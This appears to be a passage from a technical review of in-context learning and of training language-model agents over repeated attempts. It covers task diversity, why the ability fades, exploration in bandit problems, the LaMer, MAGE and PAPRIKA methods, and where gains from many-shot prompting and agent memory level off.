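Most of the networks either copied or memorised, but not both. Networks did both when a few characters were very common and most were rare, roughly as words are in many languages. Recurrent networks of the same size did not learn to copy, whichever of these data they were trained on, although the recurrent networks of 2016 had learned from context when every task required it.

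### How many tasks are enough

A network can use its context and still be limited to the tasks it was trained on. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on linear regression, varied the number of training tasks, and tested the networks on new tasks. Each task was a different set of coefficients, and each prompt contained up to 16 noisy examples.

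For example, suppose each task has one coefficient, the training tasks were y = x and y = 3x, and the new task is y = 2.2x. At x = 1, the correct answer is 2.2. With the noise level used in the paper, a network that has learned only the two training tasks predicts about 2.7 after one example and 3.0 after five. Its prediction gets worse because the additional examples push it toward y = 3x, the closer of the two training tasks. Ridge regression, which allows any coefficient, predicts about 1.8 after one example and 2.1 after five.

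With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformers behaved like the first network, which knows only its old tasks. With more tasks, they moved towards ridge regression. The effect of adding more examples of the same tasks depended on how many tasks there were. Below a threshold of between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, the extra examples made the transformers more like the first network, but above it they made them more general, even though memorising the finite set of tasks would have given a lower training loss.

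### Why the ability can fade

More training can also remove in-context learning. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with handwritten characters for up to 50 million training steps, instead of the original 500,000. Every training sequence was bursty, so copying alone could solve the task. The networks learned to copy, then slowly lost the ability and relied on memorised labels, while the training loss kept falling. Deeper networks also lost the ability. Using more characters slowed the decline, and L2 regularisation, a penalty on large weights, seemed to prevent it.

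Chan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning*, explain the fading as a choice between two predictors. One memorises a label for each item, and the other copies labels from the context. For each input, the model comes to rely on whichever has the smaller error. In their analysis, the error of the memorising predictor shrinks roughly as

(C − 1)/2 × ln N / N

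where C is the number of classes and N is how often the item has appeared in training. With ten classes this gives about 1.0 after ten appearances and 0.03 after a thousand. The error of the copying predictor has a floor, because some labels in the context are irrelevant. With one irrelevant label among eight, their bound puts the floor at about 0.03. Copying is therefore better for an item that has appeared ten times, and memory takes over after roughly a thousand appearances.

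This also explains why rare items matter so much. Most items in a long-tailed vocabulary appear too rarely for memorising to work better than copying. Noise has a similar effect. When Chan, Chen and colleagues made the inputs noisy enough, memorising never became reliable and copying did not fade.

The researchers saw a mild version of the effect in a real language model, Google's Gemini Nano 1, which has 1.8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned it on eight facts about where people live, such as that Kaitlyn lives in Kingston, and then gave it prompts that placed the same people in other cities. The original model always answered from the prompt, while the fine-tuned one sometimes gave the memorised city. So if an agent learns both from its prompt and in its weights, a fact trained into the weights can later override a correction in the prompt.

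Gibson and colleagues trained transformers on Markov chains and found two thresholds in the number of training chains, one at about 94 and the other, by extrapolation, at about 7,000. With fewer than 94 chains, the network memorised them and never developed the induction head, a circuit that works on any chain. Between the thresholds, it developed the induction head but later lost it as it memorised the chains. Above 7,000, it should keep the induction head however long training continues.

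Above the first threshold, the induction head forms before the network memorises the chains, because memorising takes longer when there are more chains, while the induction head's formation time stays the same. Above the second, the network can no longer store all the chains. Between the two thresholds, the general ability lasts for a time proportional to 1/(7,000 − K)², where K is the number of chains. By this formula, it lasts four times as long with 4,000 chains as with 1,000.

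If storage sets the upper limit, a larger network should need more variety before it generalises permanently. The regression experiments of Raventós and colleagues support this, since more layers or wider embeddings raised the threshold and a stronger penalty on large weights lowered it. These results all come from small networks trained on artificial data, and large language models have not obviously lost their in-context learning through long training. Web text contains so many rare names, terms and formats that these models may never run out of items for which looking back at the context works better.

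### What ordinary text contains

Ordinary text is therefore good training for using the context. Raventós and colleagues note that very little of this text is formatted exactly like a question-and-answer prompt, but looser forms are common. A textbook works through three problems before setting a fourth, and a glossary defines one term after another in the same layout.

To learn across attempts, a network must train on a rarer kind of document, one that records several tries at the same task in order, with the result of each, and in which the later tries are better. Even datasets made for training agents usually lack such records. Nikulin and colleagues compared ten of these datasets, including the 596 tasks behind DeepMind's Gato model, and found only one that might work, a collection of StarCraft II games that researchers could sort by the players' ratings to imitate a single player getting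 better.

People also tend to publish finished work. A program on the web is usually the version that worked, without the failed versions or their test scores. In this respect, web text resembles the expert recordings that Laskin and colleagues used to train a transformer, which did not learn to explore from them. There are exceptions, such as program version histories and forum threads where someone posts an error, tries the advice and reports back. But few of them include a score for each attempt or follow one task through dozens of tries.

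Burstiness may even have trained language models to repeat their mistakes. In ordinary text, a phrase that has appeared once on a page is likely to appear again, whether or not it was any good. A model trained on billions of such pages will tend to repeat a failed program in its prompt, as the models of Kwon and colleagues and of Gumaan did. No experiment has shown that burstiness causes this repetition, but the remedy would be the same as in 2016, which was to train the model over several attempts at one task and reward it for the later ones.

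## Training language models over several attempts at one task

An agent that learns by trial and error must sometimes try options that look worse than its current best one, because that option's good results may have been luck. Language models given a record of their own choices often settle on one option early and keep choosing it instead.

Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues showed this in *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (2024) with a game of five buttons. One button paid out 60% of the time and the other four 40% of the time, and the prompt contained every earlier choice and its result. GPT-4 played 20 games of 500 rounds each with the plainest prompt. In more than 60% of those games, it never pressed the best button again after an early stage.

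A very simple rule leads to the same mistake. Suppose an agent presses each button once, then always presses the one with the highest average reward. The best button gives no reward on its first press 40% of the time, and at least one of the others gives a reward on its first press 87% of the time. Both happen in about 35% of games, and the agent then never presses the best button again, because an average above zero can never return to zero.

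Krishnamurthy and colleagues found only one combination of model and prompt that explored well. The model was GPT-4, and the prompt hinted that exploring was worthwhile, asked for step-by-step reasoning, and replaced the raw history with averages that outside code had computed for each button. The same prompt with the raw history failed. Code can easily average the results of five buttons, but an agent that writes a new program on each attempt has no comparable results to average.

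Nie, Su and colleagues (2024), in *EVOLvE*, followed Gemini 1.5 Flash over 1,000 choices. The share that went to the best option was 9.3% after 100 choices and 10.7% after 1,000. The share for UCB (upper confidence bound) went from 32.7% to 65.0%. UCB chooses the option with the highest value of

average reward + α × √(ln t / n)

where t is the number of choices so far, n is how often the agent has tried this option, and α sets how much it explores. With α at 1, after 100 choices, an option with an average of 0.55 over 50 tries gets 0.85, while one with an average of 0.4 over two tries gets 1.92. UCB therefore tries the neglected option again. Showing Gemini both parts of this sum for every option raised its final share only to 16.8%.

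Fine-tuning Gemini on recorded UCB games, much as in Algorithm Distillation, worked better. In pairwise comparisons with other models and methods, the fine-tuned model won 65.6% of the time, up from 27.7% before fine-tuning, while UCB won 90.6%. But this approach needs a good algorithm to record, and nobody has one for writing software or searching a shop.

### Newer models still explore badly

Some newer models do well on the simplest version of the problem. In *Semantic Bandits*, Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) gave three models a choice of three options with meaningless names such as "f4tjo5". Qwen3-32B and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite lost about as little reward as UCB. But the rewards in these runs had no random noise and the prompt listed each option's average, so trying each option once was enough to find the best. When the worst option was named "Highest", Qwen's loss rose from about 0.16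 to between 0.71 and 0.90, on a scale where 1 means choosing the worst option every time, while Gemini's stayed below 0.3.

Early commitment also appears in less artificial settings. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), agents chose 50 times which of two other agents should do a job. They typically settled on one within the first few rounds, and in many runs it was the worse one. Sampling at a higher temperature is unlikely to fix this, since *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) reports that it mainly changes how the choices look and leaves the underlying strategy as it was.

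Karim and Keon (2026), in *Explore or Confirm?*, tested five models on a simulated laboratory campaign. The agent had 60 noisy measurements to find a good protein among 160,000 candidates, and it could use each one to test a new candidate or re-test an old one. On an artificial set of candidates, simple scripted strategies used 24% to 38% of their measurements for re-tests, while Opus 4.7, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 used 75% to 94%. GPT-6.1 Sol was close to the scripts at 44%. Gemini 3.1 Pro re-tested too little, at 14%, so it often chose its winner based on a single lucky reading. All five models ended with a worse candidate than the simplest script.

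The three models that re-tested too much seem to have been short of new things to try, since a list of untried candidates cut their re-testing. A summary of all the readings changed their behaviour by at most five percentage points, so they had not lost track of their results. The models ran with reasoning switched off or set to a minimum, which may have made them look worse than they are.

In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and three other models choose experiments from seven sets of real chemical and biological data. The models wrote about exploring in 92% of their reasoning traces, but a stronger stated intention to explore did not lead to more novel choices. They kept proposing close relatives of the candidates already in the prompt, and an explicit instruction to explore did not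 change this.

Akke and colleagues then removed the past candidates from the prompt and let the models learn from the results only through a statistical tool. The models chose uncertain candidates about as readily as Thompson sampling, but their final results did not reliably improve. The effect of having past candidates in the prompt looks like the copying that makes models repeat failed programs. It could also explain why false rewards make so little difference in some experiments, since changing the rewards leaves the same attempts in the prompt.

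### Why ordinary training gives a useful failure no credit

Training might make a model explore where instructions don't. But the usual kind of reinforcement learning treats every attempt separately, so it tends to train the model not to explore.

Suppose the agent in the date task uses its first attempt to print every test input and convert nothing. All ten tests fail, so the reward is 0. The agent can now read in the log which formats the tests contain, and its next program passes. Ordinary training rewards each attempt separately, so it makes the second program more likely but gives the first no credit, although the second depended on it. A first attempt that guessed at the formats and passed four tests would have received a higher reward.

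Exploration within a single attempt doesn't have this problem. If the agent opens a test file and then writes a correct program in the same episode, the final reward also counts towards opening the file. Actions lose credit only for rewards earned in later episodes, and the 2016 networks avoided this because they were trained on the total reward over a whole series of episodes.

Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, applied the same idea to language models with a method called LaMer. The model gets up to three episodes at one task, always from the same starting state. After a failure it writes a reflection in the manner of Reflexion, which goes into the prompt for the next episode along with the record of the failed one. A success ends the series. Leaving aside the discount within an episode, the return for episode n is

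G_n = R_n + γ R_{n+1} + γ² R_{n+2} + ...

where R is the reward of an episode and γ is a cross-episode discount, normally 0.6. If the three rewards are 0, 0 and 1, the third episode has a return of 1, the second 0.6 and the first 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. Ordinary reinforcement learning would have given the first two nothing. The reflections are also part of the training, and each earns credit from the episode that follows it.

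This matters most for hard tasks, where GRPO gets no signal if every first attempt in a group fails. With cross-episode returns, a failed first attempt followed by success on the third gets a return of 0.36, and one followed by two more failures gets 0, so the update can favour the more useful failure. The signal is noisy because a useless first attempt gets the same credit if the agent later succeeds by luck, and only averaging over many series can separate the effect of useful information from luck.

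The higher the discount factor, the more exploring is worth. Suppose an agent can either guess on every attempt, with a 30% chance of success each time, or use the first attempt to look around, which succeeds only 10% of the time but raises its chance on each later attempt to 80%. With a discount factor of 0.6, guessing has an expected return of 0.48 and looking around 0.58. With a factor of 0.2, guessing is better, with an expected return of 0.35 compared with 0.25. In the experiments, a factor of 0.6 worked best for two tasks, and one around 0.9 worked best for MineSweeper, where the agent must find hidden mines.

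### What LaMer gained

Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small model, on three tasks with its reasoning mode switched off. In Sokoban, the agent sees the whole board and must push boxes onto targets. In MineSweeper, it must open the safe squares of a board with three hidden mines. In WebShop, it must buy a product that fits a description. The strongest ordinary method was GiGPO, a variant of GRPO that also compares actions taken in the same state. Both GiGPO and LaMer used 24 episodes per task for each update, but GiGPO ran them separately while LaMer ran them as eight series of three.

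The table gives the percentage of tasks solved on the first attempt and the percentage solved at least once in three.

| Method | Sokoban | MineSweeper | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, separate attempts | 6.8 → 12.9 | 4.5 → 8.6 | 1.4 → 2.3 |
| Untrained, with Reflexion | 6.4 → 12.1 | 5.5 → 9.8 | 2.7 → 3.5 |
| GiGPO, separate attempts | 41.6 → 44.1 | 52.0 → 55.1 | 73.4 → 75.2 |
| GiGPO, with memory when tested | n/a → 47.9 | n/a → 60.4 | n/a → 74.0 |
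| LaMer | 42.4 → 55.9 | 44.1 → 74.4 | 67.8 → 89.1 |

Reflexion improved the untrained model's results barely more than extra attempts alone would have. A 4-billion-parameter model apparently either can't write useful reflections or can't follow them until it has been trained to.

GiGPO's small gains from extra attempts are more surprising. If it had an independent 52% chance of success on each attempt at each MineSweeper board, it would solve 89% of the boards within three attempts. It solved 55.1%, so it must have failed the same boards in nearly the same way each time. Of the boards it lost on the first attempt, it solved only 6% on the second. LaMer solved 40% of its first-attempt failures on the second attempt and 24% of the rest on the third.

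Part of that difference may arise because LaMer's attempts varied more than GiGPO's, and an agent that varies its attempts solves more boards even if it learns nothing between them. Jiang and colleagues did not report how the LaMer model performs over three attempts with its memory removed, which would have measured this directly. Giving the GiGPO model the same kind of memory at test time closed 5 of the 19 points between the two methods on MineSweeper and 4 of the 12 on Sokoban, but did not help on WebShop. A model trained on single attempts therefore makes some use of its earlier attempts, though much less than a model trained to use them.

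On the first attempt, LaMer scored 8 points lower than GiGPO on MineSweeper and 6 points lower on WebShop. That is a reasonable tradeoff if failure does no harm. In a real shop, however, a failed WebShop episode would often mean the customer had received the wrong product, so GiGPO is the better choice if the agent is allowed only one purchase. The lower first-attempt score is not inevitable, since with Llama 3.1 8B as the base model LaMer was ahead on the first attempt in both of the tasks tested. But on Sokoban that model improved by less than 3 points over the next two attempts, so most of its advantage there did not come from learning between episodes.

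Training also took about twice as long. Separate attempts can run in parallel, but the second episode of a series can't begin until the model has finished and reviewed the first.

### Reflections without the attempts

The memory normally held both the old attempts and the reflections on them, but Jiang and colleagues also trained versions with only one or the other. The numbers are again the percentage of tasks solved within three attempts.

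| Memory between episodes | Sokoban | MineSweeper | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past attempts only | 34.8 | 69.5 | 89.3 |
| Reflections only | 56.4 | 80.5 | 92.8 |
| Both | 55.9 | 74.4 | 89.1 |

Adding the past attempts to the reflections made the results slightly worse on two tasks and clearly worse on MineSweeper. Jiang and colleagues suggest that reflections alone give shorter and more focused guidance. Another possible reason is that the model copied from the past attempts, a problem Gumaan reduced by replacing failed actions with descriptions. The experiment does not separate the two explanations, because removing the attempts both shortens the prompt and leaves less to copy.

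On Sokoban, the version with only past attempts did worse than GiGPO without any memory, so training across episodes was not enough by itself on that task, and the model also needed a usable form of memory. But on WebShop, the raw attempts alone worked as well as the combination.

### Household tasks left out of training

The strongest evidence that LaMer carries over to new tasks comes from ALFWorld, a text simulation of housework. Jiang and colleagues trained models on four kinds of task: moving an object, examining one under a lamp, cleaning one and heating one. They tested them on two others, cooling an object and moving two objects. LaMer succeeded on 81.0% of the cooling tasks and 50.2% of the two-object tasks, compared with 58.1% and 36.0% for ordinary reinforcement learning.

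Heating and cooling are similar tasks. An agent that can find an apple, carry it to the microwave and put it on a table needs to change only one step to use the fridge. LaMer's lead was also about as large on cleaning, which it had practised, as on cooling. The result shows that its advantage holds when the task changes slightly, but the scores don't show whether the agent learned more between attempts or was better at household tasks from the start.

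The same limit applies to harder versions of the games, which had the same rules but more boxes or more mines than in training. Both methods did worse on them, though LaMer kept a lead of about 10 points on the hardest Sokoban boards and 5 on the hardest MineSweeper boards.

### MAGE and the reward for improving

LaMer rewards success in any episode, and earlier success counts for more. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *MAGE*, wanted an agent that uses its early episodes to prepare for the last one. Their method rewards each episode for its improvement on the one before:

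D_n = R_n − R_{n−1}, with R_0 = 0

The differences add up to the last episode's reward because the intermediate rewards cancel. If the rewards are 0, 0 and 1, the differences add up to 1. If the rewards are 1, 1 and 0, the differences are 1, 0 and −1, which add up to 0, so the agent gets no credit for two early successes if it fails at the end.

A discount between episodes makes the cancellation only partial, and MAGE uses 0.6, as LaMer does. Under standard discounting, the three rewards would have weights of 0.4, 0.24 and 0.36 in MAGE, compared with 1, 0.6 and 0.36 in LaMer. MAGE therefore puts a larger share of the total weight on the final episode but still gives the model some reason to succeed early.

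MAGE was also built for games against opponents. During training, the agent plays several episodes against one opponent, drawn from a pool of opponents with different habits. The agent isn't told which opponent it is facing and has to work that out from its reflections on earlier games. The update compares rewards only among games against the same kind of opponent, because beating a random player shows less skill than beating a strong one. When Yang and colleagues mixed opponents within the comparison groups, the success rate at tic-tac-toe fell from 67.2% to 54.7%.

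| Task | GiGPO | LaMer, rerun | MAGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 41.4% | 60.2% | 67.2% |
| Kuhn poker | 65.6% | 59.4% | 65.6% |
| ALFWorld | 88.3% | 89.8% | 91.4% |
| Sokoban | 71.9% | 68.8% | 77.3% |
| WebShop | 79.7% | 70.3% | 100% |

MAGE came first or tied for first on every task, but some of its leads are tiny. All the scores are consistent with a test of 128 games, which would make its lead over LaMer on ALFWorld two games. Kuhn poker, a three-card version of poker, can't be used to distinguish the methods, because an untrained model already scored 64.8% against a theoretical maximum of 65.6%.

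The rerun of LaMer matters more for the general question. It did worse than GiGPO on Sokoban and WebShop, where LaMer's developers had found it 12 and 14 points ahead. When Yang and colleagues changed only the reward in their method, MAGE, to LaMer's version, the model improved by about 0.8 points over its attempts at WebShop, compared with 21 in the original LaMer experiment. The new runs used Qwen3-4B with its reasoning mode on, along with different prompt lengths and penalties for long answers, and any of these could explain the difference. Researchers also tend to tune their own method more carefully than a rival's. The sizes of LaMer's and MAGE's advantages will remain uncertain until someone reproduces both results under the same conditions.

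MAGE's tests against unfamiliar opponents are less informative than they appear. Against a much stronger tic-tac-toe program than those used in training, the agent's share of draws rose from 81.2% to 100% over the episodes. But perfect defence guarantees a draw at tic-tac-toe against any opponent, so the agent may have corrected its own mistakes without learning anything about the program. A better test would use an opponent with an unusual weakness that the agent could exploit only after noticing it.

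### PAPRIKA and a wider range of tasks

*Training a Generally Curious Agent* (Tajwar, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) takes almost the opposite approach with a method called PAPRIKA, which trains one model on many kinds of task but gives it a single episode at each. The ten task groups include twenty questions, Wordle, Battleship, a murder mystery, customer service and a slot-machine problem. In all of them the agent has to gather information before it can succeed, so the reward at the end of the episode can reinforce the questions that led to success.

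Llama 3.1 8B first generated many varied attempts, usually 20 per task. For each task, Tajwar and colleagues paired the best attempt, meaning the one that succeeded in the fewest turns, with a randomly chosen worse one. The model then trained on the good attempts, and afterwards on the pairs with a method called direct preference optimisation. This method increases

log [π(better) / π_old(better)] − log [π(worse) / π_old(worse)]

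where π is the policy in training and π_old is the policy before this stage. Preferring short successes favours informative questions, since an agent that halves the possibilities with each question needs fewer of them.

Training on all ten groups raised the average success rate by 47% of its original value without noticeably harming the model's other abilities. The more important test was to train on nine groups and measure performance on the tenth. On the slot-machine problem, where the agent has 20 pulls to find the best arm, this raised success from 42.25% to 62.25% without anyone supplying an algorithm like UCB. On Mastermind, a code-breaking game, the gain was minimal, even though the training set included Wordle, in which the player also narrows down a hidden code from feedback on each guess.

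PAPRIKA shows transfer between games with different rules, which neither LaMer nor MAGE demonstrates. But the transfer covers only the fairly narrow skill of asking useful questions and keeping track of the answers within one conversation, and the slot-machine test consisted of a single problem. Because PAPRIKA never gives the model another episode at the same task, its results don't show whether the model would learn from a failed episode.

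### A general ability or a strategy for one family of games

The LaMer agent might have learned how to learn from failure, or just a routine for MineSweeper in which it opens a few squares, notes where the mine went off, and avoids that square next time. Its published scores are not enough to tell which. The LaMer paper claims transfer only to harder versions of a task and to similar tasks, and the older experiments with small networks give no reason to expect broader transfer.

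An experiment requiring fairly little compute could run the trained model on the same boards under three conditions: with its own reflections in the prompt, with reflections from a different board, and with none. It would record the success rate of each attempt separately. If reflections from the wrong board work just as well, the agent benefits from being prompted to vary its play and is not learning about the current board. If only its own reflections help, the agent is using what it learned about the board in earlier attempts.

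That would still not distinguish a general ability to learn from failure from a good MineSweeper routine. To test for this, one could change a rule without telling the agent, for example by making each number count the mines in its square's row instead of those in the neighbouring squares. An agent with a fixed routine would keep misreading the numbers and losing for the same reason, while one that had learned to learn from failure should notice the contradiction and do better by the third attempt. Some failures would be ambiguous, because a 4-billion-parameter model might be unable to work out the new rule under any training. Telling a second copy of the model the new rule would show whether it can play by that rule at all.

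Amayuelas and colleagues propose another test, which checks whether an agent choosing between two actions that are about equally likely to succeed prefers the one that would reveal more. A series of episodes provides a natural control, because information is most useful on the first attempt and has no later use on the last. An agent that explores in order to use what it learns should lose this preference when it knows that no attempts remain, whereas one whose behavior has merely become more varied would explore just as much on its last attempt as on its first.

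The broadest test would combine the two lines of work by training a model over several attempts at each of PAPRIKA's games, while holding out whole groups of games. It would then measure how much the model improves from its first attempt to its third on an unfamiliar game, compared with a model trained on the same games one attempt at a time. A higher score on the first attempt would show only that the model played better, not that it had learned to improve between attempts.

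## Where improvement from the prompt levels off

Even an agent that learns from each attempt eventually reaches a *plateau*, the level at which more experience of the same kind no longer improves its performance. If the date programs score 0.4, 0.7 and 0.8, and the next twenty all score 0.8, the agent's plateau is 0.8.

Real curves are harder to read. On a test of 200 questions that a model gets right half the time, the standard error is about 3.5 percentage points, enough to hide a steady gain of one point per measurement. Researchers also tend to double the amount of experience between measurements. A two-point gain from 8 to 16 examples takes 8 new examples, while the same gain from 512 to 1,024 takes 512. On a chart that spaces these measurements evenly, a curve can therefore climb steadily long after the gain from each new example has become too small to justify adding more.

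### Five reasons for a flat curve

The date agent could be stuck at 0.8 for quite different reasons, and each has its own test.

| Cause | In the date example | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing is left to gain | The last two unit tests are themselves wrong | Inspect the remaining failures, or switch to harder tasks of the same kind |
| The window is full | Each new program pushes out an old one | Count the tokens, then shorten the entries or use a larger window |
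| The model reads long prompts badly | The one useful test log sits among forty others | Keep the useful entries and vary the amount of irrelevant text around them |
| New entries repeat old ones | Every program fails on the same two dates in the same way | Swap some entries for different ones of the same length |
| The model can hardly produce what the task needs | The code for the leap-year rule is beyond it | State the rule in the prompt and sample many programs |

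Extra entries can stop helping because the model reads long prompts badly or because the entries repeat each other. Adding irrelevant text can distinguish the two, since it should lower the score if the model reads long prompts badly and change little if the entries were merely redundant. Stating the rule in the prompt tests whether the model lacks information or ability. If the next program passes all ten tests, the model could have written it all along. If a hundred programs written with the rule in the prompt all fail, another hundred records of failure are unlikely to help. The solvers in *Feedback Friction* levelled off even though their feedback came from a model that knew the answers, so missing information explains only part of their plateau.

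Varying the length of a model's reasoning can also help show whether the prompt is missing information. *An Asymptotic Theory of Chain-of-Thought in In-Context Learning* (2026) describes a regime in which a model refines its answer step by step, but the error converges to a value above zero because the prompt has too few examples to determine the answer. In that regime, further reasoning helps less and less, while more examples still reduce the error. If neither helps, the error has another cause.

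### From a few examples to thousands

The best-measured improvement curves come from prompts that contain solved examples. Early prompts had room for only a handful, but in *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (2024), Agarwal, Singh and colleagues used longer context windows to supply hundreds or thousands. Accuracy often rose with the number of examples, especially on tasks with structured answers, and then levelled off or fell. These curves probably overstate how well models learn from experience in the prompt, because every example comes with a correct answer, while an agent's own record contains many failures.

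In *Test-Time Adaptation via Many-Shot Prompting*, Upasani, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B on Banking77, the bank-question task with 77 categories. Accuracy improved until the prompt had 50 to 70 examples per category (3,850 to 5,390 in total). Few other tasks showed improvement over so many examples. *MatheMagic* (2025) had models infer an altered rule of mathematics from examples, *Iterative In-Context Learning to Enhance LLMs Abstract Reasoning* (2025) used algebra problems, and *AdapShot* (2026) used several language tasks, including answering science questions (OpenBookQA) and judging whether a sentence answers a question (QNLI).

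| Task | Model | Where the curve peaked or flattened | With more examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank questions | Llama 3.1 8B | 3,850 to 5,390 examples | Little further gain |
| Science questions | Llama 3.1 8B | 256 (76% correct) | 73% at 512 |
| Does the sentence answer the question? | Qwen2.5 7B | 256 (78% correct) | Gradual decline |
| Altered mathematics | GPT-5 | About 32 | Flat |
| Altered mathematics | Llama 3 8B | Up to 128 (at most 32.7% correct) | Sharp drop |
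| Algebra | Gemini 2.0 | About 10 | Mostly a decline beyond 50 |
| Graduate-level science, with worked reasoning | Llama 3.3 70B | 4 | Decline |

The smallest models in *MatheMagic*, Qwen2.5 with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, showed no clear improvement at any number of examples. GPT-5 learned the same altered rules from the same kind of prompt, so the small models seem to have lacked the ability to learn them. On the science questions, the computer ran out of memory at 1,024 examples.

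Some of the declines may be noise. When Upasani and colleagues shuffled the same examples into ten different orders, accuracy on the bank questions varied by 2% to 3%, which is about the size of the drop on the science questions. The sharp drop of Llama 3 8B on altered mathematics is less likely to be noise.

Upasani and colleagues attribute the levelling-off to repetition. Once there are enough examples to identify the pattern, more of them add mostly redundant keys and values, and in very long prompts they also compete for attention. One of their comparisons supports this explanation. When they chose the examples most similar to each new question, performance peaked at only 77 examples and got worse as the number grew, whereas random choice held up better. Examples that all resemble the question also resemble one another, so each new one adds less.

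The 70-billion-parameter Llama was more accurate than the 8-billion-parameter one with few examples, but the smaller model caught up as the prompt grew, and the larger model's accuracy fell with the largest prompt. On this task, extra examples could partly make up for a smaller model.

Sometimes a few examples work about as well as hundreds. *Distilling Many-Shot In-Context Learning into a Cheat Sheet* (2025) compared prompts containing 8 examples with prompts containing 250 or 400, using Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. With the larger sets, accuracy went from 86.3% to 82.3% on competition mathematics, from 94.5% to 95.1% on school mathematics, and from 57.1% to 56.7% on graduate-level science. The model also put its answer in the wrong format more often, so part of the loss came from the length of the prompt rather than from errors in the mathematics. A condensed "cheat sheet" written from the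 examples did better than the full set but no better than the 8 examples. The model had learned these subjects in pretraining, and the examples mainly helped it with how to answer.

Repetition cannot explain every plateau, though. *MachineLearningLM* (2025) continued a model's pretraining on prompts with many examples, to teach it to use them when making predictions from tables of data. Going from 8 to 512 examples then improved its accuracy by more than 15%. The same increase improved the accuracy of OpenAI's o3-mini by about 1.8% and GPT-5-mini by about 4.7%, and o3-mini got worse between 64 and 512 examples. The trained model kept improving up to 1,024 examples, so the later examples must have contained useful information. o3-mini levelled off because it could not extract that information from the prompt.

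### Agents with growing memories

An agent that keeps working collects far more experience than fits in one prompt, so its improvement depends on what it stores and what it retrieves. Shen and colleagues varied the two separately. Their agent, built on a 36-billion-parameter model with fixed weights, made four attempts at each training task and stored only tasks with at least one success. This produced 1,135 records for WebShop and more than 13,000 for mathematics. For each new task, a search retrieved the records of the most similar stored tasks, normally four for WebShop and eight for mathematics.

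The researchers first increased the number of records retrieved. Performance could fall once the prompt became very long if the records were raw trajectories. Lessons that the model had condensed from its attempts gave the same performance with fewer tokens and worked better in longer prompts. The difference was largest in WebShop, where a raw trajectory includes many pages of products the agent never bought. Condensing therefore raised the plateau without changing the weights or collecting new experience.

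Next they kept the number of retrieved lessons fixed and changed the size of the memory by grouping similar lessons into more or fewer clusters and keeping one lesson from each. The agent did badly with very small memories, but it did better with intermediate sizes than with everything it had stored. The likely cause is repetition among the retrieved lessons. With a full memory, an agent asked to buy running shoes may retrieve four nearly identical lessons about running shoes and none about checking the return policy. Poor search doesn't explain the result, because the retrieved lessons became steadily more relevant as the memory grew. Nor does a full context window or a longer prompt, because the agent retrieved the same number of lessons each time.

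The curve doesn't quite show how an agent improves with experience, because each smaller memory was selected from the full one. An agent that has completed only 300 tasks can't choose its 300 most representative lessons out of a thousand, so it would probably do worse than the curve indicates. The result is more useful for deciding when to trim a memory than for deciding when to stop collecting lessons.

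Shen and colleagues measured the balance between relevance and variety by scoring each set of retrieved lessons on its relevance to the new task minus 0.6 times the average similarity among the lessons. The score's correlation with improvement on mathematics problems was 0.25, so it explained only about 6% of the variation. A search that added variety by drawing lessons from several groups of related concepts improved results on WebShop but made no clear difference in mathematics.

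The timing of practice may matter as well. *In-Context Learning can Perform Continual Learning Like Humans* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied prompts that contained several artificial tasks, one after another. Some models retained a task better when practice on it was spread out, and retention was best at an intermediate spacing.

### Long sequences of professional work

Shen and colleagues built the memory first and tested the agent afterwards. An agent in use has to build its memory as it works, over months of related assignments. *Continual Learning Exam* (Zhao, Tu and colleagues, October 2026) tests agents in this way, with 120 tasks from professions such as accounting, engineering and law. Each task has five levels, and an agent must pass each one to reach the next. A submission passes only if it meets every item on a checklist. In one task, a chip team uses an old processor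 design. The agent identifies which later bug fixes affect the team's chips, measures the bugs, adapts the fixes, checks the design's security, and then writes a notice for customers, reusing its earlier results throughout.

The weights stay fixed, but the harness, the software that runs the model and manages its prompt, may carry notes and procedures through the whole series of tasks. Zhao and colleagues tested 17 combinations of harness and model. The best, Anthropic's Opus 5 in Claude Code, passed 42.2% of the levels with one submission per level. When it could revise a failed submission after feedback, it passed 47.7% and completed 28 of the 120 tasks. The median gain from feedback and revision was 5.3 percentage points. With revision allowed, the median system passed the first level of 62.5% of tasks and all five levels of 8.3%.

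Agents would show that decline even if they were learning, so it doesn't by itself show a plateau. The checklist grows from an average of 19 items at the first level to 37 at the fifth. An agent with an independent 98% chance of meeting each item would pass a 19-item level 68% of the time and a 37-item level 47% of the time. It also has to pass every earlier level before it can try the last one.

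A change in which tasks remain could explain another set of figures that seems to show the opposite. The median system passed the second level on 55% of the tasks that had passed the first, and the fifth level on 80% of the tasks that had passed the fourth. The tasks that reach the fourth level are the ones that suit the agent. If half the tasks were easy, with a 90% chance of passing each level, and half were hard, with a 30% chance, the pass rate among the remaining tasks would rise from 60% to 75% to 84% over the first three levels without any learning.

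Zhao and colleagues point out that testing whether the agents improved from experience requires a stateless baseline, with the memory reset before each task. They did not include that comparison, and they grouped the scores by level, not by position in the series of 120 tasks. The gain from feedback doesn't show that the agents improved from experience either, since a second submission would raise the pass rate even if the feedback were useless. The exam therefore shows how far agents still are from reliable professional work over long sequences, but not whether accumulated experience helped them or where its benefit stopped.

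It does show that results depend heavily on the software around the model. Zhao and colleagues ran the same six models in two harnesses, Hermes-Agent and OpenClaw. With feedback, the models passed an average of 28.2% of levels in Hermes-Agent and 16.8% in OpenClaw. The harnesses differ in more than memory, so context may not explain the whole gap, but a score on such a test depends on the harness as well as the weights.

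### A prefix written by gradient descent

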